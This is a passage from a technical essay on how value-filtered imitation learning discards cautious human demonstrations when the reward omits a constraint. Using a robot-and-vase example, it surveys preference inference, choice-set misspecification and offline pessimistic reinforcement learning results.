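Margins do help with constraints that sacrifice almost no reward. If both corridors took five steps, the critic would rate them equally, so the ordinary Q-filter would discard the demonstration and the learner would have no reason to prefer the empty corridor. Even a small margin would keep the demonstration and lead the learner to spare the vase. When a constraint sacrifices more reward, the demonstration must pass the filter, and the penalty from the cloning loss for turning left must also outweigh the 2 extra points of reward.

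Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε and gradually reducing it. This makes sense if the margin is meant to help an inexperienced learner, but if it is meant to preserve caution, the schedule only delays the loss of that caution. At the fork, the robot turns left soon after ε drops below 0.29.

Another option is to exempt some human data from the comparison. Amin and colleagues label each action in the training data as positive or negative, depending on whether its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. They train the robot on both kinds and then instruct it to act as in the positive examples. A careful detour could therefore get a negative label. However, they exempt two kinds of data from this test. When an operator takes over to correct the robot, they always label the correction as positive, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well.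 When they first adapt the robot to a particular task, they also label all the demonstrations of that task as positive, because this gave slightly better results.

These exemptions protect the person's cautious actions along with everything else they did. Demonstrations lose this protection when later rounds recalculate their labels from updated value estimates. Corrections keep their positive labels, but an operator can only correct a problem they see.

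### Larger sacrifices look like larger errors

The length of the right corridor determines how much the demonstrator gives up for the vase. Someone who values the vase at 5 points goes right if that adds up to four steps, is indifferent at five, and goes left beyond that. The table shows how selective imitation treats each demonstration this person would give.

| Steps on the right | Reward given up | Weight at temperature 1 | Weight at temperature 2 | ε must exceed |
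|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The more reward a person gives up, the stronger the evidence that they had a reason, and a method that infers constraints would use the gap in reward this way. Selective imitation instead uses the same gap to measure how badly the person performed, so the most cautious demonstration gets the lowest weight and needs the widest margin.

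This ordering is a problem because people tend to give up more reward for serious matters. A courier gives up 1 point by taking one step to the side to avoid a puddle, but 50 points by stopping for 50 steps to help someone who has fallen. At a temperature of 1, the weight of the second demonstration is practically zero. Any rule that depends only on the gap in specified reward is therefore more likely to keep demonstrations of minor courtesies than demonstrations of duties to people in danger.

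An inaccurate critic sometimes preserves caution by accident, because random error can change the sign of a small advantage. This is most likely for the constraints that sacrifice the least reward. If the critic's estimate of the gap between the two corridors has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, it will wrongly rate the right corridor higher about 16% of the time when the true gap is 1, about 2% of the time when the gap is 2, and almost never when the gap is 4.

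### More data and more critics

Collecting more data, training for longer or combining several critics can fix an inaccurate critic, but the critic at the fork is already accurate, so these remedies only make it more certain that the cautious demonstrations will be discarded. A thousand more recordings of careful people would all show a return of 5 for the right corridor, because no reward in the recordings depends on the vase, and the critic's estimate of 5 would become more certain.

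Extra careful recordings have some influence under soft weights, because they can outnumber the hasty ones. To keep the share of left turns at 5% after a single round at a temperature of 1, careful recordings would have to make up 99.3% of the data, or 99.9% for a sacrifice of 4 points. Repeated rounds would shrink even that majority.

Longer training does not look promising either. In Grigsby and Qi's experiments, the advantage estimates adapted to the scale of the reward in the first few thousand updates and changed little afterwards. The learner soon settled on cloning a small fraction of the data, although Grigsby and Qi had expected it to clone most of the data at first and become selective later.

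An ensemble is a group of critics trained on the same task, whose estimates the learner combines. Researchers use ensembles because a single critic tends to overestimate some actions, and the actor then learns to choose those actions. Grigsby and Qi's learner averages two critics when it computes an advantage. Averaging reduces random error, so it also removes most of the accidental protection described above for the fork. Averaging four critics with independent errors halves the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The chance of keeping a demonstration with a true gap of 1 point then falls from 16% to 2%.

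Some methods use an ensemble more cautiously by taking its lowest estimate, which lowers the value of actions that the critics disagree about. This can hold a learner back from the left corridor while it has little experience there, but the restraint comes from unfamiliarity and has no connection with the vase. Once the robot has made the trip a few hundred times, the critics agree on a value of 7 and the restraint disappears.

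### Experimental evidence

The derivation shows what a converged learner will do if its critic is accurate and a constraint is binding. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, and a brief search found no experiment that tests it directly by giving a value-filtered learner demonstrations from careful people, withholding the constraint from its reward, and counting violations.

The closest result comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained critic-regularised regression (CRR) as one of their comparison methods. CRR clones recorded actions according to their estimated advantage, and Grigsby and Qi place it in the same family as the Q-filter. Lee and colleagues trained it on the reward alone, although the tasks also had a safety limit. The tasks used four simulated machines: a pole balanced on a sliding cart, with a limit on the cart's position; a two-legged walker, with a limit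 on joint speeds; and a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both with limits on joint angles. On average, the cart and the walker were supposed to break their limits on fewer than 10% of steps, and the other two on fewer than 30%.

The recordings came from programs that another algorithm had trained to respect limits of varying strictness. In the main test, 80% of the recorded runs satisfied the limit. The cart and the walker had 1,000 runs each, and the other two had 5,000 each. Plain cloning generally produced a policy that stayed within the limit but earned very little reward. CRR earned much more, but Lee and colleagues report that it "does not ensure that the constraints are satisfied".

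The fork predicts this pattern. Lee and colleagues note that reward and cost generally trade off, so their data mixed low-reward, low-cost runs with high-reward, high-cost ones. A filter that favours high reward will tend to favour high cost, even if four runs in five are safe. Plain cloning copied the majority, so its safety depended on most runs being safe. When the team reduced the share of safe runs for the walker to 50% and then 20%, costs rose for every method.

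They also tried a version of CRR with a second critic for the cost and a multiplier that raised the penalty when the policy broke the limit. In the main test, it had a somewhat lower cost than plain cloning on three of the four machines, but clearly less reward. It did not keep the walker within its limit across the different mixtures of data. Withholding the cost is therefore probably not the only cause of the problems in these experiments. Estimating a policy's cost from recordings alone is difficult, and the critics were not accurate in the sense assumed here.

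The result differs in other ways from the case of a careful human demonstrator. The data came from programs, some of which broke the limit, so the filter could select shortcuts that were already there. A learner given only careful demonstrations would have to find the shortcut itself. Lee and colleagues plot averages over five runs and do not report which recorded actions CRR discarded, so part of the higher cost could come from critic error or from the policy drifting into unfamiliar states.

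A small experiment could test this directly. The side-effects gridworld of Leike and colleagues already has a specified reward, a hidden performance function and a box that an agent taking the shortest route pushes into a corner. Researchers could record people taking the longer route that keeps the box out of the corner, then train one learner with the Q-filter and another with the cloning loss always on. They would need to record the filter's decision at the step where the two routes divide, because overall success rates would not reveal it. If this account is right, the filtered learner should keep the box out of the corner at first, then start pushing it in at about the point where its specified return overtakes the demonstrators'.

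## Telling deliberate caution from error and habit

Keeping every demonstration that the critic rates below the learner's own action would protect the careful turn at the fork, but it would also keep every dropped block and wasted step. A person who goes right gives up 2 points of specified reward. There are at least five possible reasons, and the recording looks the same for all five. The person may be careless, not know that the left corridor leads to the goal, be pushing a trolley that does not fit through it, always go right out of habit, or want to spare the vase. The learner should always keep the right turn only in the last case. Selective imitation is meant to override it in the others.

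### What ten identical choices rule out

Repeated demonstrations help rule out carelessness. Suppose people choose using a softmax, the roughly rational rule used for the laptop, with the return multiplied by a factor β for how sensitive they are to it. With β = 1, someone who cares only about the specified reward compares a return of 7 on the left with 5 on the right and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. The chance that ten such people all go right is about 0.12¹⁰, or 6 in 10 billion.

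If people value the vase at 5 points, the left route is worth 2 points to them. Each person then goes right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%, and all ten go right with probability 0.6. Ten right turns are therefore about a billion times more likely if people value the vase than if they go right by random error.

Consistent behavior can rule out noise but not a bias that everyone shares. Suppose all ten people learned the building from a floor plan that omits the left corridor. They would all be certain to go right, so ten right turns are slightly more likely under ignorance than under caution. If instead each person independently had a 10% chance of not knowing about the corridor, the probability of ten right turns would still be only about 1.5 in 10 million.

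The designer then has to rely on what seemed likely beforehand. If they gave a 50% chance to people caring about the vase and a 1% chance to a faulty floor plan, the odds after ten right turns are about 31 to 1 that people care about the vase. Watching more people trained on the same plan would not improve those odds, because people misled by the plan would turn right every time.

Changing the scene is more informative than adding people. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that only people in the last row care about the vase.

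| Why people go right | Chance that ten out of ten do | If someone removes the vase | If someone points out the left corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 6 in 10 billion | Mostly left | Mostly left |
| Unaware of the left corridor | 1 | Right | Mostly left |
| Unable to use the left corridor | 1 | Right | Right |
| Habit | About 1 | Right | Right, at least at first |
| Sparing the vase | 0.6 | Mostly left | Mostly right |

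If the designer removes the vase, only people who were trying not to break it will switch from right to left. The test is easy to run, but the designer must already suspect that the vase explains their route. If people were avoiding a wet floor in the same corridor, removing the vase would change nothing, and the designer might wrongly conclude that they were acting out of habit.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

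Even a perfect record of what people do in every situation would not be enough to determine their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward R, which the person wants to maximise, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes any bias or lack of skill. Both are unknown, and the learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

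For any policy π and any reward R, some planner produces π when given R. This is true because one such planner ignores R and always produces π. Someone who always goes right at the fork may plan well and value the vase. They may instead care only about speed and have a planner that turns right out of habit, whatever the reward. Or they may want the vase broken and reliably choose the worst option by their own standards. Knowing the specified reward is not enough to distinguish these cases, because the theorem applies to every R, including the specified reward minus any unstated penalty.

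Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple. An account in which the person wants nothing and the planner just reproduces their behaviour is among the simplest of all. These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a realistic account of a human is longer than these empty ones.

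The vase-removal test has the same gap in principle. A person who goes left once the vase is gone might not care about vases but have a planner that reacts to them. The recordings do not rule this out, but nearly all observers would reject it because they already hold beliefs about what people want and how sensibly they act. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and a robot lacks them unless its designers supply them. People must share many of them, Armstrong and Mindermann point out, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

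Those assumptions will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake can distort the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this for the softmax rule and similar models of behaviour. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. For these models, two almost identical policies can come from rewards whose distance is close to 1. If the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. These are worst cases over a very wide range of rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the range might avoid some of them.

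In their analysis, a learner that assumes the wrong β infers a reward that is too large or too small overall, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The wrong β matters more when the learner holds the specified reward fixed and infers only the missing penalty. If 95% of people go right, the inferred penalty for breaking the vase is about 5 points with β = 1, 3.5 with β = 2, and 8 with β = 0.5. All three estimates explain the right turn, but they give different predictions about whether the person would walk five extra steps to avoid the vase. The learner could first estimate β at forks where nothing fragile is at risk.

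### Options the demonstrator never had

When a person doesn't know about an option or can't take it, the learner makes the same mistake of assuming they could have chosen it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

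Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person chose the best path from a limited set, and a robot inferred from that choice how much the person disliked lava and delay. The robot did this once assuming the person's real set of options and once assuming a wrong one. Regret was the true reward lost by using the wrong set. The team ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

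Average regret was close to zero when the person could choose the best path and the robot knew it, even though the robot was only partly right about their other options. When the person lacked the best path but the robot assumed they had it along with all their real options, regret averaged 0.23. It averaged 2.06 when the robot also overlooked some of the real options. At least half the trials of each kind caused no loss, so the 2.06 average came from a few large failures, the worst of them 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the poorest option in the set the robot imagined, and the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

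When someone takes a longer route because they don't know about the left corridor, a learner watching them mistakes this for a deliberate choice and tries to infer a reason. In one of the lava grids, the robot considered shorter paths that crossed the same amount of lava and concluded that the person liked long paths.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large set of assumed options, because this makes the most damaging mistake less likely. But when the robot is inferring caution, any assumed option that the person did not take may seem declined, so a large set can yield constraints that forbid too much. They also suggest checking the set with the person, which avoids this problem. The robot can ask whether the person knew about the left corridor and could have used it.

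### Estimating skill together with preference

People also differ in how well they carry out what they intend. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is an expert will treat a novice's errors as preferences. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) proposed estimating skill and preferences together. Its model gives each person preference weights and a level of randomness, where low randomness means high skill. After each demonstration, the robot updates the probability of every combination of weights and randomness.

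They tested it in simulated spaces divided into zones, such as roads with a preferred direction and areas to avoid. Assuming the wrong skill level led to about 100 times as much regret as estimating skill and preference together. The comparison favoured the joint method because the team deliberately chose the assumed skill from the wrong group and included the correct answer among the joint method's candidates. When its candidates were missing the correct answer, the joint method's regret was about six times higher.

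The team then applied the method to recordings of six people who had each steered a robot once through a simulated warehouse. One of them took a fairly direct path and never entered a restricted area. The method could not determine whether this person was skilled and did not care about using the preferred roads, or was unskilled and did not care about the restricted areas. A robot programmed according to the second explanation might enter those areas.

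More drives would probably have helped here, because unskilled people make different mistakes each time. More drives would not help with habit or shared ignorance. The model represents lack of skill as randomness, so any consistent departure from the best route counts as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same criticism of softmax models in general, that repeated suboptimal actions lead to wrong inferences.

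Practice might offer another clue, since experience should reduce clumsiness but not respect for the vase. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses demonstrators who start out suboptimal and improve. It proves guarantees for some combinations of learner and inference method, and shows that no guarantee is possible for others. But practice can also reduce ignorance, if people discover the shortcut, so a change in behaviour does not show whether they were clumsy or unaware of the shortcut before.

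### Variation across demonstrations

People tend to be more consistent in how they handle things they care about than things they ignore. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this difference to decide what a robot should ask about. In a setting similar to the kitchen example, a robot arm carries coffee across a table with a laptop on it. A person concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at varying distances, even though they want the robot to keep away from it. Their recordings then look the same as those of someone who doesn't mind the robot going near the laptop.

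The robot begins with a list of features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup, and measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations. To judge whether the variation is large, it compares it with the variation in simulated demonstrations where people did or did not attend to the feature. It then tells the person which features were neglected, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the two sets, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest. A language model removes irrelevant features beforehand, so the robot does not ask about a fork or an apple.

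In simulation, the robot received 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more. Asking about features with high variation generally recovered the person's preferences faster than asking about random features.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot only asked for more demonstrations, first performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. They measured how well the paths favoured by the learned reward served the four stated aims, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best test paths.

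| What the robot did before asking | Average change in the measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed the task | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The difference was statistically significant, but much of it came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. The team applied the special weighting only when the robot had named a feature, because otherwise it had no information about what people were attending to. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the special weighting, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature also made the result worse, by 0.017. People did not find the question that named a feature less work, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

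The study shows that a question can direct a person's attention. It does not test whether a robot can tell inattention from indifference, because the robot always named the right feature and nobody was truly indifferent to the laptop. The team had told everyone to care about all four aims.

Low variation is also weaker evidence of deliberate caution than it appears. Ten people may all avoid breaking the vases in the left corridor because they don't know the corridor exists, or because they always turn right. Comparing them with simulated demonstrators would reveal this only if some of the simulated demonstrators shared that ignorance or habit. High variation can mislead too. Someone who always keeps the cup at least 30 cm from the laptop may pass it at 35 cm on one trip and 80 cm on the next. For a minimum distance like this, the closest approach is more informative than the spread.

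### Asking about the places where the critic disagrees

A critic could help the robot decide when to ask a question, because its ratings show where a person gave up a lot of specified reward. If many people gave up reward at the same place, random error is unlikely, and one question may settle which of the other explanations is correct. At the fork, the robot could ask whether the person would still go right if the vase were gone. If the robot has no concept of a vase, it could ask why the person went right.

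Asking about every apparent sacrifice would be impractical because the critics in Grigsby and Qi's tests rated so many recorded actions as worse than average. Asking only where the sacrifice is large and the behaviour is consistent would shorten the list. But this would miss duties that arise only once, such as stopping for someone who has fallen, so a single large sacrifice may also be worth asking about.

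### When overriding is right

Some precautions in a demonstration come from the limits of the human body. A person picks up a hot mug by the handle because the side would burn their fingers, and walks around a table because they cannot reach across it. A robot with a metal gripper and a long arm may need neither precaution. Freedman and colleagues distinguish what the robot can do from what it believes the person could have done. The robot should interpret the detour using the person's reach, then plan using its own. If it copies the detour, it loses reward on every trip without protecting anything.

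The same action can have both kinds of reason. A driver slows down near a school partly because human reactions are slow and partly because speeding cars frighten children. Only the second reason still applies to a machine that reacts faster.

Demonstrators also break rules that they endorse, so a learner that copies them faithfully will copy the violations too. The six people in the warehouse recordings set their own rules by marking roads with a direction of travel and areas that the robot should not enter. They then steered the robot through the building, and Carreno-Medrano and colleagues counted violations on every drive. All six people went the wrong way on their own roads, for between 3 and 40 steps, and one entered a restricted area six times.

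Overriding would have improved some of these drives. The two longest, at 168 and 176 steps, also had the most wrong-way travel, so a critic that counted steps would rate them poorly and a filter would be right to drop them. But the same critic would favor a violation that saved steps, and selective imitation would keep it. Inferring preferences from the drives did not reliably restore the rules either. The best routes under the inferred preferences had fewer wrong-way steps for four of the six people but more for the other two. For one of those two, the number rose from 23 to 37 because the inferred preferences placed no value on the roads that person had drawn.

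When the reason for a demonstration is uncertain, the better choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that people go right to protect something worth 5 points. Going left then has an average true return of 7 − 5p, while going right returns 5 either way, so going right is better when p is above 0.4. If the object is worth 50 points, that threshold drops to 0.04. Even a weak suspicion that going left endangers a person would justify keeping the detour until someone has asked the demonstrator about it.

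## Staying within the demonstrated data

A learner can keep the detour without knowing the reason for it, as long as it only does things that someone did in the recordings. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try an action to see what happens, can come close to following this rule. Its main safeguard is meant to protect against inaccurate critics, but can also protect against an incomplete reward.

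### Scoring unfamiliar actions low

With a fixed dataset, the actor tends to drift toward actions that are missing from the data and that the critic overrates. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this "proxy-hacking", because the policy exploits the critic's errors in regions without data. Trying these actions would soon reveal the errors, but an offline learner cannot try them.

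The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers an action's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate. In a medical example from *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), an optimistic program might recommend a treatment that looked effective in limited data, whereas a pessimistic one favors treatments backed by scientific evidence.

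Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) is a simple method of this kind, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the ordinary Bellman update with a penalty subtracted. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this version:

Q(s, a) = r + V(s′) − k/√n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the recordings contain action a in state s, V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and k sets the strength of the penalty. An action that never occurs in a state gets a fixed value lower than any recorded route could have.

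Suppose 100 people go right at the fork, nobody goes left, and k is 1. Each of the five steps on the right carries a penalty of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the right turn's rating is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The left turn has no recordings and gets the lowest value, so the robot goes right and doesn't break the vase, even though it has no information about vases. The support of a dataset is the set of states and actions that occur in it, so a shortcut nobody took lies outside it.

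This protection does not depend on how much reward the demonstrator gave up. Selective imitation gives almost no weight to a courier who spends 50 steps helping someone who has fallen. A pessimistic learner keeps that behaviour if every courier who met a fallen person stopped to help, because no recording shows a courier walking past. This works only if the learner's state description includes the fallen person.

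The protection does not depend on the demonstrators' reason either. If all 100 people went right because of a faulty floor plan, the robot would never use the left corridor, even in a building without a vase. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes the same point about factory scheduling, noting that a learner with narrow data cannot distinguish poor actions from untried ones. The robot can still drop a mistake if some demonstrators avoided it. If half the people pause at the fork and the other half walk straight on, the robot learns to skip the pause.

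### Training on the wrong reward

Li and colleagues measured how much the recordings contribute by replacing the true reward in each dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its own negative. Their main example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. The true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up, so the negated reward favours falling over immediately.

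The table shows average scores over 10 runs for a pessimistic learner called ATAC. Hopper and half-cheetah are tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline learning. The expert hopper recordings themselves score 108.5.

| Dataset | Plain cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
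| Hopper, varied behaviour | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert mixed | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the hopper task's medium dataset, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. With every wrong reward, it stayed upright for at least 997 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 with the true reward and 457 in the recordings. The recordings end when the hopper falls, so the only way to stay within the data for long is to stay upright. The half-cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, whether it runs well or badly. Staying within the data therefore did not favour good running, and performance fell by about half when the reward was wrong.

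The team trained about 16,000 learners using five methods. They used 15 D4RL datasets and 15 object-handling tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each Meta-World task had 10 recordings of a competent program and 100 of the same program with random noise added. When the task was to insert a peg, plain cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with the wrong ones. When the task was to pick objects from a bin, cloning succeeded 72% of the time and ATAC only 41%, even with the true reward.

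Training offline is not enough by itself, because the results depended heavily on the method. ATAC and a related method, PSPI, are provably pessimistic and were generally the most robust. CQL, a popular method, scored 81.4 on the medium dataset for a two-legged walker with the true reward, but between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues also gave the methods an advantage that a designer with only the wrong reward would not have. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they chose the strength of pessimism that scored best on the true reward. They then reported results from new runs, which guards against luck but does not remove the advantage.

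Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had independently found, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, that many offline methods performed surprisingly well on D4RL with a zero or constant reward. They attributed this to the methods' similarity to cloning, which needs no reward when the data come from experts. On a maze task with randomly generated goals, removing the reward significantly reduced performance. Similarity to cloning can explain the expert rows in the table but not the medium hopper result, where ATAC with a zero reward beat cloning by about 40 points.

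*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reran the three wrong rewards to screen its own datasets. It treats a dataset as unsuitable for testing whether a learner has picked up people's preferences if wrong rewards do well on it. A brief search found no dedicated replication or rebuttal from 2025 or 2026.

### Recordings that stop at the violation

A pessimistic algorithm can learn to act cautiously even when most of the recordings show failures, provided that those recordings end when the failure happens. Li and colleagues show this with a five-by-five grid containing a key to reach and lava to avoid. Of 500 recordings, 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 end when the agent touches the lava. Cloning imitates the majority, enters the lava and earns a return of −1.19. PEVI earns 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and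 with each of the three wrong ones.

PEVI avoids the lava because no recording contains an action taken after touching it. The state at the end of a cut recording therefore gets the lowest value, and that value spreads backward to the steps that led there. Cloning compares only how often people took each action in the current state, so it can choose a common action that leads to a state with little or no data.

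In the fork example, suppose an attendant stops the recording whenever somebody breaks the vase. The left corridor then leads to a point with no recorded next step, so the robot avoids that corridor even if most people took it. But the attendant has to recognise a broken vase as a reason to stop. Recordings of successful trips also need a clear mark that the task is over. Li and colleagues added such a mark to Meta-World, where successful and failed recordings would otherwise all last 500 steps and look equally safe.

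### The problem that a pessimistic learner solves

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem, although nobody gives it a constraint:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0

The cost c is 1 for any state and action outside the support and 0 for any inside it. The learner therefore maximizes the recorded reward while almost never leaving the data. This has the same form as the safety problem of Lee and colleagues, but the cost counts departures from the data instead of broken limits.

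The proof considers every reward function that agrees with the recorded reward r inside the data and may be much lower outside it. A pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that stays within the data, whichever of these functions is correct. One of them is r − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ for each step outside the data's support. A policy can only do well under that function if it rarely leaves the support. The argument does not require r to be correct. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) reaches a compatible result for PEVI, in which the size of the pessimistic penalty depends on the recorded states and actions but not on which of them have reward labels.

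Staying within the data helps only if the data are good, which Li and colleagues measure with what they call positive data bias. They consider the policies that nearly solve the constrained problem for each reward the learner might receive, including wrong rewards. If the worst of these policies earns ε less true return than the best possible policy, the data have a positive bias of 1/ε, which is infinite when ε is zero.

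With 100 recordings of the right corridor and none of the left, the only policy within the data goes right. It earns the best true return, 5, so the loss ε is 0 and the bias is infinite. If the recordings also include complete trips down the left corridor, the specified reward leads the robot left, where it earns a true return of 2. The loss is then 3 and the bias falls to 1/3.

Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Careful demonstrations can therefore make up for a reward that omits the vase.

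The claim also assumes that the recordings cover the best policy. Suppose everyone in the recordings was in a hurry and went left. The designers notice the broken vases and subtract 5 points for each one. The reward is now correct, but the robot still goes left because it has no recordings of the right corridor. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset can persist in the same way, and that a new reward will not easily correct them.

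### Safety tests

Li and colleagues also ran tests resembling the situation at the fork, because the reward left out the safety constraint. They used 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point robot or car performs one of four tasks at two levels of difficulty, and unsafe steps carry a cost. The team deleted those steps and trained ATAC and PSPI on the ordinary task reward. For each dataset, they compared the results with the best of several safety methods, which used all the data and were given the cost limit.

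| Method | Datasets within the cost limit, out of 16 | Cost on the four circle tasks, where the limit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC on filtered data | 9 | 2.79 to 5.96 |
| PSPI on filtered data | 6 | 2.39 to 5.99 |
| Best safety method for each dataset | 7 | 0.69 to 2.53 |

ATAC stayed within the limit slightly more often than the specialised methods, but it earned less reward on 11 of the 16 datasets. This is good evidence that filtering the data can achieve much of what an explicit constraint does, but weaker evidence for the claim that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe. The filtered data contained no unsafe steps, yet ATAC exceeded the limit on seven datasets, even though the limit allowed a total cost of about 34. Deleting an unsafe step leaves the steps leading up to it in the data, so a learner with imperfect control may still take an unsafe step. Li and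 colleagues call these results preliminary, and each comes from only three runs.

The team also needed the cost labels to filter the data and to choose a strength of pessimism that produced a safe learner. Designers who never thought of the vase would have no such labels. If every demonstrator were careful, designers would not need to filter the data, but these experiments did not use careful human demonstrators.

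### A few recorded violations

One hurried person who takes the shortcut can put it back within the data's support. Suppose 100 people go right, and a few others go left, break the vase and carry on to the goal. PEVI rates the left turn at 7 − 3k/√n, where n is the number of people who went left. The table shows how large n must be before the robot prefers the left corridor.

| Strength of the penalty, k | Rating of the right turn | People who must go left |
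|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 20 | −5 | 26 |

A stronger penalty helps keep the robot on the right, but once 36 people have gone left, no value of k is enough, because the left route has fewer steps and so collects fewer penalties.

Collecting more data makes this worse. If 5% of people go left and k is 5, the robot goes right until there are about 430 recordings. Beyond that, it goes left on every trip because the data include enough left turns for their higher reward to determine its choice. Plain behavior cloning on the same recordings would go left on only about 5% of trips. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of case. They note that imitation can work well when an expert occasionally takes very poor actions, even though such data have no positive bias.

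### Wide coverage and wrong rewards

Researchers often advise collecting varied data, since a learner cannot choose a good action it has never seen. Li and colleagues argue that this advice can backfire when the reward is unreliable, because a learner can stay within varied data in many ways and has only the reward to choose among them. The hopper results fit this explanation. With varied recordings, ATAC scored 101.5 under the true reward but 48.1 under the negated one, whereas its scores on the expert recordings hardly changed.

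The trade-off would arise at the fork if it also had an empty middle corridor that took four steps and that none of the careful demonstrators used. The designers could also record a test program that wanders through all three corridors. With plenty of data, the robot would take the middle corridor and raise its true return from 5 to 6 if the reward were correct, but under the specified reward, which omits the vase, it would go left and its true return would fall to 2. Because the possible gain is 1 point and the possible loss is 3, the wider data are worth having only if the designers are more than 75% sure that the reward is correct.

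Wider coverage can cause trouble even when nobody breaks a constraint. Suppose people carry tea across ten kitchen tables, each with the laptop in a different place. Someone will take the straight path on a table where the laptop is out of the way. If the robot's state includes only its arm, the cup and the coaster, the straight path will then look familiar on every table. Pessimism will keep the robot off that path when the laptop is in the way only if the robot can tell the tables apart.

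### What new experience changes

Pessimism keeps a learner within its data, but learners that gather their own experience usually need to explore beyond it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the standard online principle as optimism, which favours uncertain actions to encourage this exploration. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claim to offline learning. An online learner can reach behaviour that no demonstrator showed, so its reward has to rank that behaviour correctly too.

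Even a pessimistic robot loses its protection at the fork once it begins to explore. Suppose it starts with the 100 careful recordings and a k of 1, and 10% of the time it picks randomly between left, right and waiting, with equal probability. It will turn left about once in 30 trips, so after roughly 60 trips it will have gone left twice. If it reached the goal both times, the left corridor will have the higher rating. As with an ensemble of critics, the restraint disappears as the corridor becomes familiar, because the penalty k/√n shrinks with each trip down it. A penalty for departing from a fixed copy of the demonstrators' behaviour would not shrink with repeated trips.

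## Penalising departure from the demonstrator

Pessimism stopped protecting the vase once the robot had made a few trips down the left corridor. Designers can impose a more lasting restraint by fitting a policy to the demonstrations, freezing it, and penalising the learner for departing from it. This penalty applies however much experience the learner gathers. The frozen policy is called the anchor policy, written π₀. Researchers have used such penalties to train simulated robots from a few recordings, and AI developers have used them to keep chatbots close to the text they first learned to imitate.

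### The penalty and its solution

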